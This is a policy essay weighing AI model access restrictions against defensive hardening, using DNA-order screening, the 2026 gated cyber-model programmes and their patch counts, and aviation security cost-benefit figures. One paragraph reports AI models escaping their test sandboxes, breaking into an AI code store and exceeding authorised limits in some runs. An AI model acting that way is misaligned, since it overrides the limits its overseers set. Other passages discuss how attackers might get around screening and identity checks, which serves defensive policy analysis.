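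The share of attackers that model safeguards must then stop depends on the share the regulator will tolerate getting past both barriers. The next table sets that limit at 5% and assumes that every attacker needs both the model and a DNA order, and that the two barriers fail for unrelated reasons.

| Orders screened | Dangerous orders caught, if screened | Share that passes screening | Share of attackers the safeguards can let through |
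|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 70% | 44% | 11% |
| 80% | 97% | 22% | 22% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 25% |
| 95% | 97% | 8% | 64% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

At 80% screening coverage, safeguards still have to stop nearly four in five attackers, but at 95% they have to stop only about one in three. If out-of-date software catches 70% instead of 97%, the share that gets past screening doubles, and safeguards have to let through about half as large a share of attackers to make up for it.

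Meeting Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 would not be enough to relax restrictions on AI access much. The goals include more than 80% of suppliers screening orders, and 90% of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If every supplier had the same number of orders, and the tenth of screening suppliers that failed the tests caught nothing, about 28% of dangerous orders would get through.

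These shares also assume that attackers choose suppliers at random. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen passes every time. If half of attackers know and the rest choose at random, 61% pass at 80% coverage, instead of 22%. This is why both IFP and Sentinel Bio want to keep it unclear which suppliers would let an order through. The new US policy may make that harder, because laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who can see the list can also see which suppliers aren't on it.

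An attacker might also try several suppliers. With a 22% chance of success at each, three independent tries would succeed at least once about 53% of the time. But if the first supplier to flag an order tells the police, and they act on it, the attacker doesn't get a second try and the chance stays at 22%. Safeguards therefore matter more when suppliers refuse orders without reporting them, even if their screening software is equally good.

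On the trial's central estimate, withholding the models of mid-2025 would have prevented about two successes per hundred beginners. If screening stopped 78% of the beginners anyway, withholding the models would prevent only about one success per two hundred beginners. Screening and restricting the models are therefore substitutes here, as the general formula implies, provided that screening works equally well against people with and without AI.

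### Detecting an outbreak

Detection happens after an attacker has succeeded, so it reduces the harm but not the number of attempts, except by persuading some attackers that an outbreak would achieve too little. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every four days. It reaches 12,800 infections on day 28 and about 102,000 on day 40. A health agency that detects the disease on day 28 instead of day 40, and can stop it at once, prevents seven eighths of the infections, but not the first 12,800.

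Real detection systems have gained this sort of time. In the winter of 2021–22, a US programme that tests arriving air travellers found two new branches of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, one 7 days and the other 43 days before any other American report. The programme was looking for a virus that laboratories already knew how to find, so its record doesn't show how quickly anyone would notice an unfamiliar one. According to the Homeland Security Newswire summary, the company Radical Numerics claims that its own AI model can identify natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

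Early warning and response are complements. A warning is useless without a response, and a stock of good masks prevents far more infections if workers put them on in the second week of an outbreak than in the sixth. Gronvall regards DNA screening as only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Esvelt's 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* combines all these measures. Delay means keeping dangerous biology out of more hands, with steps including a ban on experiments to identify viruses that could cause pandemics, legal liability for laboratories, and universal DNA screening. Detection would involve sequencing whatever genetic material is in samples and looking for anything that grows exponentially, so it wouldn't require knowing the pathogen in advance. Defence means protective equipment good enough to keep essential workers at their jobs, and lamps that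 kill germs in indoor air. Delay allows time to develop the other two, as in Toner's adaptation buffer, so restriction and hardening are complements until the equipment is in place, and more like substitutes afterwards.

Detection works differently when the disease used in an attack doesn't spread from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Once doctors recognised the disease, officials put 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million. Recognising it limited the deaths, but much of the cost came from the response, so better detection might not have saved much money.

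### Should safeguards follow the state of screening?

The companies' rules are based mostly on the model itself. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 and OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent both depended on what the model might enable a beginner to do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes one outside condition, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That condition does not depend on whether anyone screens DNA orders. The new US policy and the bills in Congress put duties on people who buy and sell DNA but do not set how strict AI safeguards must be.

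Formally linking AI safeguards to screening coverage would have some advantages. As the table shows, the same safeguard can be far too weak at one level of coverage and stricter than necessary at another. A rule that allowed looser filters once independent tests confirmed 95% coverage would restore researchers' access to the legitimate biology that strict filters block. It would also give AI developers a commercial reason to go beyond signing letters and help small suppliers screen. The rule could also require tighter safeguards if screening got worse. Monrad and colleagues expect that screening might get worse, and say they would then give it lower priority.

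An AI developer faces considerable practical obstacles to relying on screening, which it doesn't control and can't easily observe. American rules have already had an 18-month gap, and a future president can rewrite the present policy. Screening also has to cover suppliers worldwide, because people in every country use the same models. China has 34% of suppliers. If none of them screened (some may) and every other supplier did, about 36% of dangerous orders placed with randomly chosen suppliers would get through, even with software that catches 97%.

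The calculation treats the 97% as fixed, but looser safeguards could make screening less effective. A model that helps a beginner with laboratory work may also help them disguise what they are ordering, and the screening software missed thousands of AI-designed variants before the 2025 patches. Screening would then resemble the staff training that caught only human-written emails, and looser safeguards would undo part of its benefit. A regulator would need NIST to test screeners against people using the model whose safeguards are in question.

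Some threats also don't require an order for synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that DNA can be altered in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and dangerous organisms exist in nature and in freezers. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that the US Defense Department for years shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and abroad. It also reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard way to identify it. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens for this reason.

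If 30% of attackers (an invented figure) did not need to place an order, about 46% of attackers would get past screening at 80% coverage and 97% detection. Raising coverage to 95% would only cut that to about 35%, and perfect screening would leave 30%. To meet the 5% limit, safeguards would have to stop at least five in six attackers, even with perfect screening.

This suggests tying the safeguards to DNA screening separately for each kind of request. Where help is useful only to someone who must then order DNA, screening that is worldwide and tested could justify a looser filter. Help with growing or spreading an organism that an attacker could get elsewhere would stay restricted, however widely DNA orders were screened, until detection and response could limit the damage. Developers could tighten a filter within days of a failed screening test but loosen it only after several successful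 tests in a row, because an engineered virus would be hard to contain once released, even if the filter were quickly restored.

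## Cyber models in 2026: what gated access and patching have shown

Researchers in biology have mostly tested one barrier at a time, but in cybersecurity, AI companies spent much of 2026 restricting access to their most capable models while using the same models to harden software. This is the first large trial of Toner's advice to use a delay for building defences. However, nobody designed it as an experiment, and the companies themselves report most of the results.

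| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview |
| May | OpenAI introduces Daybreak, its access programme for defenders |
| June | A US export-control order suspends two later Anthropic models until 30 June |
| 10 August | OpenAI offers Daybreak in two tiers, Blue and Red, and adds GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red |
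| By October | Anthropic has three access tiers for vetted security professionals |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers |
| 1 December | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two OpenAI models have beaten its hardest test |

Anthropic (2026) launched Glasswing with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It said that Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It wanted the owners of that software to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's Daybreak started the following month, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI describes Blue as the starting point for most defenders, with general-purpose models and safeguards adjusted for work such as code review and malware analysis. Red offers models trained specifically for security research, including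 testing whether a flaw can be exploited. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that Google also gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### From a found flaw to a fixed one

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until users install a patch for it. Before they can, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and test the patch. The gap between finding flaws and installing patches is easiest to see in Glasswing's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read these projects' code, and volunteers often maintain them.

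Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance reports 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 patched.

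Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was early in the 90 days that the software industry usually allows between finding a flaw and publishing it, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

The first reason largely no longer applied when Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger, about five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 26,153 findings, of which fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even if the higher number is right and all those patches were for flaws disclosed by 22 May, more than two thirds of the flaws disclosed by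 that date would still have been unpatched. This is true even after subtracting all the reports that Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates.

Between the two counts, the model found about 3,100 more possible flaws and maintainers patched about 320, or roughly 90 a month. At that rate, fixing the 1,900 or so flaws already reported but still unpatched would take about 20 months. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably covers only flaws already patched, which are likely to be the easier ones.

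Anthropic's reviewers can't check findings as fast as the model produces them, and maintainers can't patch as fast as the reviewers report. Keeping the model from attackers for longer doesn't speed up either step unless somebody also pays for more reviewers and maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one attempt to speed up both, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review findings before they reach maintainers and help write the fixes.

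Some of the findings waiting for a patch aren't worth fixing. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview, and one turned out to be a security flaw. Garrity's company sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in showing that raw findings are unreliable, but he took his counts from Anthropic's own records. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't support with details.

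### How many Linux flaws OpenAI found, and how many are fixed

News reports differ on GPT-6 Cyber's results on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, credits the model with both finding and patching the flaws. The Vanguard USA relays a claim that the flaws' owners have patched all of them. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* claims only that its system "generated patches" for 948 flaws. A generated patch protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers accept it and users install the new version.

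Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the fullest account of the run, which took place in mid-October. AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that matters most for security, then reported 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on test machines, and another group wrote 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI grouped the exploits that had the same cause, which left 948 separate flaws. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

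All 948 flaws let someone who can already run programs on a machine as an ordinary user take full control of it. A gang that had tricked a hospital clerk out of a password could use one of these flaws to take over the server behind the clerk's account, but not to get in from outside. Patching them therefore mostly limits the damage after a break-in, and requiring a second code at login is still useful.

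Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so 360 were already known in some form. After ten days of scanning and checking, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 in the main version of the kernel, 43 had patches waiting, and 299 were under public discussion. Since 61 and 299 add up to 360, OpenAI seems to have counted a flaw as known if somebody had already patched it or was discussing it in public. If so, other people had also found the 61 patched flaws, and maintainers had not yet fixed any of the 588 new ones in the main kernel when the count was made.

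OpenAI's researchers check every exploit and patch by hand before sending anything to maintainers, so the kernel work has the same two slow stages as Glasswing. The checking is necessary because, in an early run, 20 of 200 claimed exploits had succeeded through a different flaw from the one assigned. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches by early November, and that independent verification of the results was limited.

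The best evidence from the maintainers' side is one remark by Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes his update of 8 November, in which he mentioned that fixes were coming in faster than new reports and called this "lovely if true". He was describing the whole kernel, not OpenAI's list. If he is right, the kernel's maintainers are coping better than the volunteers on Glasswing's list, perhaps because large companies pay many kernel maintainers.

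### Why Firefox went faster

OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Some reports again say that all of them were fixed, but Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) puts the number fixed at over 60, or about three quarters, compared with 6% of the Linux flaws.

| | Found | Confirmed | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
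|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing open source, 22 May | 23,019 | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 1,596 | 97 |
| Glasswing open source, about five months in | 26,153 | – | about 2,500 | 202 or 421 |
| Linux kernel, OpenAI | 2,308 | 1,724 (948 gave full control) | 304 critical ones | 61 after ten days |
| Firefox, OpenAI | – | 81 | 81 | over 60 |

Mozilla owns its code, employs the people who fix it and sends updates directly to users, so it doesn't have to persuade outsiders to act. Anthropic saw a similar difference with companies that used its Claude Security tool on their own code. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general release. Much hardening can therefore go ahead with models that attackers can also use, even while access to the newest model is restricted.

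The published counts include patches but not how many hospitals have installed them, and installation may be where a hospital is weakest. A hospital can often install one update whether it contains five fixes or fifty, so the work of installation need not grow as fast as the work at earlier stages. New patches don't help machines that no longer get updates, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises taking those machines offline. Anthropic recommends a second login factor, stricter default settings and good logs because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time.

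### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Patching can replace access restrictions only if defenders fix the flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its owner patches 100 of them. If attackers with a similar model would find mostly the same 100, the patches block most of what they find. If they would instead find 100 at random, only about ten would already be patched, and the owner would gain little.

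OpenAI's figures suggest considerable overlap. Others had already found 360 of the 948 Linux flaws, or 38%, and Garrity lists 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These counts are a rough measure, because many people using many tools found the known flaws. Overlap makes each patch more valuable, but it also means that people without the restricted model are finding many of the same flaws, so the restriction protects less.

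Stronger models also keep finding flaws that weaker ones missed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 more in the hardened browser. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), says Firefox was among the most heavily checked programs in the world even before 2026. On Linux, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 exploits of the same type, and GPT-6 Cyber produced 948.

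Part of that increase may come from a bigger budget and a better pipeline. OpenAI's result depended on one group of agents choosing where to look, another looking, and others testing each claim, and Anthropic now gives qualifying customers its own software for organising such searches. The capability comes from the model, tools and money together, so if a developer restricts only the model, others can still combine a weaker model with the other two. Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says public models find many flaws but are worse at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting what they find. OpenAI's results on ExploitGym, which gives a model a known flaw to exploit, fit Anthropic's view, at least on exploitation. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, but OpenAI ran the test itself.

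If attackers use models several months old, defenders may only need to fix the flaws those models can find, and a newer model does that well. Patching with a restricted model then works as long as the attackers' models stay behind.

### Hardened targets

The testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Some press accounts say Irregular also found that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, did not get past fully hardened targets, but the published assessment covers only Astra. The result can't simply be carried over to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says does better than Astra on most cyber tasks. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber at the Critical level of its risk framework, a level it defines partly by what a model can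 do against hardened systems.

AISI's test is less reassuring about the defences an ordinary company might have. Its simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

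AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. A real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace anyone watching it. The result therefore mainly concerns what happens after a break-in, when a hospital relies on its segmented network to keep intruders away from the wards.

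Zero Energy resembles the emails in the two-barrier model, where staff training stopped only messages that people had written without AI. If the network's extra controls are what stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, they help a great deal against a gang with that model but almost not at all against a gang with Astra. Keeping Astra from the gang keeps those controls effective, so restriction and hardening are complements at that level of defence. Irregular's fully hardened targets stopped Astra too, and a company with defences that good would lose much less if the restriction failed. A hospital with defences between these two levels can't tell which case applies to it without testing its own network against the newest model, and the result may change with the next release.

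### How long the head start lasts

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so the head start that began with Glasswing on 7 April would have run out between early August and early November. Garrity's audit falls within that period, and by then maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of all the model's findings and at most about a sixth of those Anthropic had reported to them. For the open-source projects, most of the head start passed before the fixes arrived. The partners probably did better with their own code, but Anthropic has published only totals and examples for them.

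For GPT-6 Cyber, the same lag would end between March and June 2027. Maintainers patched 61 of the Linux flaws in ten days, and at that rate they would finish the other 887 in about five months, around the time the lag could end. Torvalds's remark suggests they may go faster. But every company that distributes Linux then has to pass the fixes on, and phone makers and hospitals have to install them.

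The estimate of four to seven months is an average over test tasks, and each new open-weight release, such as GLM-5.3, may shorten or lengthen it. It also does not cover attackers who misuse a vetted account. Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for flaws as a hobby, told TechCrunch that he had joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driving licence. A criminal with a stolen licence might do the same.

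By the head-start formula, a longer restriction adds little when defenders deploy fixes much more slowly than attackers catch up. In the 2026 figures, this is the case for most open-source projects, while Firefox deploys fixes much faster than attackers catch up. A developer would probably prevent more harm by funding reviewers for open-source maintainers than by spending the same money to keep a model closed for another three months.

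### Restriction by order

Developers chose all but one of the restrictions in this trial. The exception was a US export-control order in June that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's newest models. The US government's AI standards centre tested them, and the suspension ended on 30 June.

The episode shows that a government can quickly restrict a model, and lift the restriction just as quickly, as long as the model runs on its developer's own computers. Such an order also cuts off defenders who rely on the model, unless the government exempts them.

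The suspension lasted less than a month, under a third of the usual 90-day disclosure period. At Anthropic's average of two weeks per serious flaw, a maintainer working on one flaw at a time could have fixed two. A pause that short gives officials time to examine a model but allows very little hardening. Testing the model can show what it is able to do and how well its safeguards hold, but whether defenders such as hospitals are ready has to be measured at the hospitals themselves. A government that wanted an order to allow time for patching would have to set both a length and a patching target, and check progress against the target before lifting the order.

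### What happened to attacks

If gating and patching worked well, fewer attacks should succeed than would have without them. Google's threat intelligence group reported in October that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number attackers exploited had followed a similar trend, according to ITPro. The rise in exploited flaws doesn't show that gating and patching failed. Attackers may have been using AI models from outside the gated programmes, or exploiting flaws that the programmes had brought to light before users installed the patches. Security teams with better tools may also have noticed attacks they used to miss.

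Counting attacks can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how many there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to nobody. Comparing Glasswing's partners with other companies wouldn't settle it either, because Anthropic picked partners whose software matters most, and such companies attract more attackers and have better security teams to begin with. It would be fairer to compare organisations that joined early with similar ones that joined late. Glasswing took in about 150 more organisations after the first month, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so researchers could count break-ins in both groups during the months when only the early group had joined.

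Each company also chooses which of its own figures to publish, which makes them less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security products, and they gain when their models look powerful and their programmes look responsible. Figures that make a programme look bad, such as Anthropic's 75 patches or OpenAI's 20 mislabelled exploits, are therefore more credible than the large totals. Anthropic's patch count also doesn't match its own ledger. An outside body with access to the full list could reconcile the two without publishing any unpatched flaw.

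Gating also restricts only customers. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's own models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into a large online store of AI code. No customer took part, so neither Daybreak's identity checks nor its tiers could have prevented it. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident, and that the model exceeded its authorised limits in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. That would reduce harm from accidents, but it would not stop a customer from authorising an attack.

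### Who should get the strongest models

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explained the reasoning behind these programmes in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which calls the approach differential access. It describes three policies, each stricter than the last. Developers promote access to low-risk capabilities and help defenders adopt them. For riskier capabilities, they give some users more access than others. For the riskiest, they deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. All three policies give defenders priority so that they can prepare before attackers have similar capabilities. Claude Security resembles the first policy, the Daybreak tiers the second, and the first month of Glasswing the third.

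Security professionals who are left out still complain, as Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, that gating handicaps them against criminals with open-weight models. OpenAI's tests support part of the complaint, because defenders in the Blue tier get hardly more help than the public with advanced work such as developing exploits. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the Blue tier's model answered 2% of requests for such work and the public version 1.5%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, answered 95%.

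OpenAI replies, in part, that Blue is meant for other work, such as reviewing code and checking patches, which is what most defenders do. It is also opening GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers within weeks and has announced $1 billion to help defenders of essential services such as power and water. The refusals also guard against misuse. If a photograph of a driving licence is enough to join Blue, loosening its filters would loosen them for criminals too, so OpenAI would need stricter identity checks first. Those checks would probably exclude some of the volunteers and small hospitals that most need help.

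Using GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue, Justicz took about two hours to find a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it. A programme limited to large companies could well have excluded him. But his is a single case, and nobody knows how many other Blue users found flaws and did not report them.

Wider access also adds to the backlog of reports that maintainers already can't clear. LWN, a publication that covers Linux development, warned after Glasswing's launch that more reports mean more work for overburdened maintainers, and that money alone won't solve this. A thousand more people searching for flaws would add to the burden if they only sent reports, but would ease it if they also sent tested patches and withdrew their mistakes. AI developers could therefore widen access first to people who can fix what they find, such as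 maintainers or a hospital supplier working on its own code. Outside researchers could follow once they had a record of reports that maintainers accepted, and Anthropic and OpenAI can already count those.

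## Aviation security after 2001: costs and benefits of each layer

Nobody has yet worked out what each part of the 2026 cyber programmes costs and how much harm it prevents. Researchers have done this for US aviation security, which grew quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mark Stewart, an engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, have estimated how much several of the measures add to the protection the others provide.

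The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, lists about 20 "layers of security". Someone trying to repeat the 2001 attacks would first have to get past intelligence agencies and watch lists, then past officers who search passengers and bags for weapons. On board, they would face crew and passengers who now expect to have to fight, and possibly an armed air marshal in plain clothes. The last layer is a locked cockpit door that resists force and small-arms fire.

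Watch lists and checkpoints resemble access restrictions. Watch lists limit who may board, as customer vetting limits who may use a gated model, and checkpoints limit what passengers may bring. Marshals, passengers, crew and cockpit doors resemble hardening because they can stop a hijacking after it has begun.

### The cost of a life saved

In 2008, Stewart and Mueller compared cockpit doors with air marshals in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*. They first had to estimate how many people would die each year without the new measures. The number could have been close to zero, since hijackings had killed nobody in the United States in the years before 2001. They instead assumed one attack on the scale of 2001 every ten years, or 300 deaths a year, which was more favourable to security spending.

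They then assumed that the measures before boarding remove half of this risk, and that cockpit doors, marshals, and passengers and crew would each remove a third of the other half, or 16.67% of the total. They also assumed, generously, that marshals travel on 10% of flights, which reduces the marshals' share to 1.67%.

Reinforced cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year and would save 50 of the 300 lives, or $800,000 per life. Air marshals cost about $900 million a year, including the first-class seats that airlines give up, and would save five lives, or $180 million per life. US regulators typically accept between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

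The equal three-way split is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Doors are worth their cost if they remove at least 1.33% of the risk, while marshals would have to remove at least 30%. Even if marshals were the only measure that worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

The comparison also shows that the two kinds of measure can partly substitute for each other. If the measures before boarding removed 80% of the risk instead of 50%, the cost per life saved would rise to $2 million for doors and $450 million for marshals. Better control over who boards would make doors worse value, though still well worth buying.

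### One break-even calculation in full

The attack rate is the hardest of these figures to defend. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, therefore leave it open and calculate how frequent attacks would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. If *p* is the number of attacks a year, *L* the loss from a successful one, *ΔR* the reduction in risk from the measure and *C* its annual cost, then:

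*net benefit = p × L × ΔR − C*

Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even attack rate, *p = C / (L × ΔR)*. Officials can then ask whether attacks are likely to be that common.

For air marshals, *C* is $1.2 billion, which includes a $950 million budget and $250 million in lost seats. To estimate *L*, Stewart and Mueller put the total cost of the 2001 attacks at up to $200 billion, mostly from the two aircraft that hit the World Trade Center, so one such strike might cost $100 billion. The attack on the Pentagon cost perhaps $10 billion. They settle on $50 billion for *L*.

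*ΔR* depends on the share of attempts that get past the other layers. Stewart and Mueller assume that each of eleven layers before boarding foils 10% of attempts, so 31% get past all eleven. They put the chance of foiling the hijacking at 5% for passengers, 10% for the crew, 1% for police officers who happen to be aboard, and 75% for the cockpit door. The share of attempts that gets past every layer except the marshals is 0.31 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25, or about 6.6%. Marshals who are on 10% of flights and always succeed would stop a tenth of these, or 0.66% of all attempts. The break-even rate is therefore $1.2 billion divided by 0.66% of $50 billion, or 3.6 attempts a year. Stewart and Mueller report 2.4 because they round the 0.66 up to 1.

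The 0.66 points are a share of all attempts, so the break-even rate has to include the 93% that the other layers stop. Their term for these attacks, "otherwise successful", misleadingly suggests that the rate covers only attacks that would beat every other layer. If we count only hijackings that nobody but a marshal could stop, the break-even rate falls to about one every four years, but even these hijackings are probably too rare for marshals to break even. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) reports no successful terrorist attack on a US airliner since 2001. Marshals would have missed nine in ten such hijackings, so if one had happened every four years, some would probably have succeeded.

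Two cheaper measures are much more cost-effective. A secondary barrier is a light gate that the crew pull across when a pilot has to open the cockpit door in flight. Fitting one to every US airliner would cost about $13.5 million a year and pay for itself if there were one attempt every 200 years. Training and arming volunteer pilots costs $22 million a year and pays for itself if there is about one attempt every 50 years.

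### What each layer leaves for the next

The next table repeats the calculation for marshals with different layers in place. The layers before boarding, the passengers and the crew are the same in every row.

| Protection of the cockpit | Attempts that get past all other layers | Reduction in risk from marshals (percentage points) | Attempts a year for marshals to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary door | 26.6% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
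| Hardened door | 6.6% | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| Hardened door and secondary barrier | 1.7% | 0.17 | 14 |
| Both, with armed pilots on half of flights | 0.8% | 0.08 | 29 |

The hardened door costs about a thirtieth as much as the marshals and cuts their value by three quarters. With all the measures in the last row in place, marshals add almost nothing, so the other layers have replaced them. Stewart and Mueller therefore suggest adding barriers, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the marshals' funding by 75%. Keeping the full marshal service as well would cost another $900 million a year and reduce the risk by only about a further 0.1 points.

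Locked cockpit doors also make checkpoints less valuable against hijackers. But checkpoints screen for bombs too, and a locked door doesn't protect against a bomb in the cabin. Hardening against one kind of attack is a poor reason to relax a restriction that also covers others. For example, a hospital's offline backups help it recover from ransomware, but they are no reason to loosen an AI model's filter on questions about pathogens.

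### Layers that weaken each other

A TSA official claims in *International Airport Review* that the layers' security value is "multiplied" when they are combined, but in Stewart and Mueller's model, an extra layer prevents fewer attacks the more layers there already are. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), which summarises a report by Brian Jackson, Tom LaTourrette and colleagues, says layers can either reinforce or interfere with each other. For instance, officers at checkpoints watch for suspicious behaviour, but the strain of screening also agitates innocent passengers, which can hide the signs the officers are looking for.

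Stewart and Mueller mention a similar problem with marshals. Passengers who think one may be on board might wait for the marshal to act. If this halved the chances of passengers and crew foiling a hijacking on every flight, to 2.5% and 5% respectively, successful hijackings would rise by about 8%. Marshals stop 10% of those, so the net reduction would be only 2.5%. Hardened doors have a drawback too, since a hijacker who gets into the cockpit can lock everyone else out.

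The European Commission's *Multi-layered security screening* points out that how officials combine the results also matters. Suppose two scanners each catch 80% of bombs and wrongly flag 10% of harmless bags, independently of each other. If officers search a bag when either scanner flags it, they find 96% of bombs but also search 19% of harmless bags. If they search only when both flag it, they search 1% of harmless bags but find only 64% of bombs, fewer than they would with one scanner.

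Attackers can also adapt to the layers. Stewart and Mueller list six strategies that Jackson and LaTourrette identified in 2015:

- choose another target or location
- change the method of attack
- hide from the defence or deceive it
- avoid the defence at the target
- attack the defence directly
- absorb its effects

Bombers changed their methods several times after the September 11 attacks. One hid a bomb in his shoes in December 2001, British plotters planned to blow up airliners bound for the United States in 2006, and another man hid a bomb in his underwear in 2009. *Deterrence, Hardening and Displacement* (Neeman, 2017) suggests that aviation security temporarily shifts the threat, as metal detectors did when terrorists turned from skyjacking to kidnapping.

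Stewart and Mueller (2018) model an attack in which a terrorist organisation tricks an innocent passenger into carrying its bomb. They set the chance that intelligence, police and watch lists stop the attack to zero, which raises its chance of success from 6.9% to 11.4%. But the bomb now needs a timer or pressure trigger, which is more likely to fail, and this lowers the chance of success to 8.8%. Evading one layer can therefore expose the attacker to another, though the attack is still more likely to succeed than without the deception.

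### When testers got through the checkpoint

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, so officers had stopped about 4%. In their 2018 model, Stewart and Mueller assume that the checkpoint stops 30% of bombers, which the test results suggest could be far too high.

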